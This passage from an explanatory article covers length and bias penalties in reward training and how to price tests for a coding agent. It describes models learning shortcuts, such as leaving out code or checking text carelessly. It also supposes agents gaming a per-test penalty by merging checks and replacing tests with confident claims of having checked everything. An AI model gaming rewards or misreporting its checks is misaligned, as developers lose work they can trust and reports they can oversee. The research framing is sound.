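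The classification also counts any change in another bias, in either direction, as a side effect. A correction that improved quality and reduced overconfidence would therefore be a contaminated success, even though most developers would be happy with that result.

The remedy is to use the corrected reward as intended, either in a short training run or to pick the best of many answers, and then measure the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking true quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models. They also prove that measuring quality and every relevant bias in the policies before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome, but in practice nobody has a complete list of biases or a perfect measure of quality.

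They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none had enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation. Five had at least one setting in which quality fell. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality.

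This does not mean that 30 corrections failed. For two of the five, the only evidence of a fall comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, in which some reward models did worse and others better. They also disagree with Park and colleagues about the length term for direct preference optimisation. In one setting, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%, a difference that Park and colleagues called statistically insignificant but Lamparth and colleagues estimate is significant.

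### Reasoning, consistency and shortcuts

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer, so a penalty that shortens the reasoning might make the model harder to oversee. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training three models on maths problems with the three length-control methods described above. They used five settings per model, which produced 15 trained versions.

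They first asked whether a model's reasoning on one case helps to predict its answer on a similar one. Other language models predicted the answers with and without access to the reasoning, and the score was

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, it removes 30% of the errors, so the score is 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to around 21%.

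The main reason was that the trained models had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B almost always predicted diabetes when a patient's glucose level was in the diabetic range and almost never otherwise. After L1 training with a medium budget, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. It often gave different answers when asked about the same patient several times. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

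The Kimi method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, yet the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across all 15 versions, changes in score tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. Each version was compared with its model before any of this training, so some of the inconsistency may come from training on maths rather than from the pressure to be brief.

The researchers also gave the models misleading hints, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, and checked whether a second model could detect the hints' influence from the shortened reasoning. It usually could, unless the shortening was very heavy. A model can admit in one sentence that a hint mattered, but it may need many to explain a diagnosis.

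A penalty can also encourage shortcuts. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, a penalty applied only to correct maths answers changed how the model handled other tasks. When the original model was asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, it checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Asking it to work step by step brought back the careful method.

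A version of the model trained for longer, with a stronger penalty by the end, also skipped parts of a coding task. When asked to move one function and return the whole program, it often made the change but left out the code after it. When the later code also needed editing, the model included it. It had apparently learned to omit text it treated as unimportant, which many users would accept in a conversation but not in a file they meant to run.

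Shorter answers may be worth some loss of accuracy to someone asking for dinner ideas, but not to someone checking a drug dose. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that an adaptive length penalty, combined with other training, made answers 28% shorter for one model and 40% shorter for a larger one. Accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points, or one more wrong answer in every 40.

### What a test should cost

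A penalty per test also has to balance the work that a test creates against the harm that it prevents. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a fix without faults and 0 for a faulty one, and loses λ for each permanent test it adds. Another test then raises the agent's average reward if the chance that the test catches a remaining fault is greater than λ.

The right price is therefore

λ = (cost of one test) / (cost of a missed fault)

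The earlier figures of ten minutes per test and five hours per missed fault give a λ of 1/30, or about 0.033. For the payments system, where a missed fault takes 500 hours, λ is about 0.00033, because each test still takes ten minutes but the reward of 1 for a working fix now stands for a hundred times as much harm avoided.

Suppose also that 40% of fixes start with a fault, and that each test catches half of the remaining faults, which the agent then repairs. After n tests, the chance of a remaining fault is 0.4/2^n. The table shows the average hours per fix spent on tests and lost to missed faults if a developer uses the same test penalty for both kinds of project.

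| Price per test (λ) | Tests written | Ordinary project | Payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.0 hours | 200 hours |
| 0.033 | 3 | 0.75 hours | 25.5 hours |
| 0.00033 | 10 | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |

The penalty on tests that suits an ordinary project leads to far too little testing in the payments system, which adds about 24 hours per fix. Using the payments system's lower penalty on an ordinary project adds less than an hour. If a developer had to choose one of these two penalties for every project, the lower one would be better as long as more than about 4% of fixes were for systems like the payments one. A penalty that varied with the stakes would be better still.

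Even a penalty per test that reflects the stakes can be too high if the reward misses some faults. If the checks used in training catch only half of the remaining faults, the agent gains only half as much reward for each test that prevents a fault. At λ = 0.033 it would write two tests instead of three, so the penalty should be halved as well. Permanent tests also protect against mistakes that developers make months later, but a reward calculated on the day of the fix omits both that benefit and the upkeep.

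If the reward penalizes each test, an agent can put twelve checks into one long test and be penalized only once. Jackson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. A penalty based on estimated review and running time would be harder to evade. If raters still wanted reassurance, penalizing tests might also lead the agent to replace them with confident claims that it had checked everything.

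Some developers already use rewards to discourage unnecessary actions. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims gets more reward for a correct answer if it uses close to the fewest tool calls among several attempts. This rule would have a serious weakness if applied to tests, because an agent that skipped testing and happened to write a correct fix would set the number of tests that other attempts are measured against, even if its next untested fix would have been wrong.

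The agent also has to judge when a test is worth adding. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies this kind of decision in simple settings, where an agent can spend resources checking its assumptions or go straight to a solution. Neither prompting nor ordinary reinforcement learning produced the best choices. Agents did better when the method had them reason explicitly about whether another check was worthwhile, and they improved again with further training. To decide whether to add a test, such an agent would need to know how uncertain its fix is, how long people will spend on the test and how much damage a missed fault would do. It may be able to estimate that uncertainty from the code, but the developer usually has to supply the other two.
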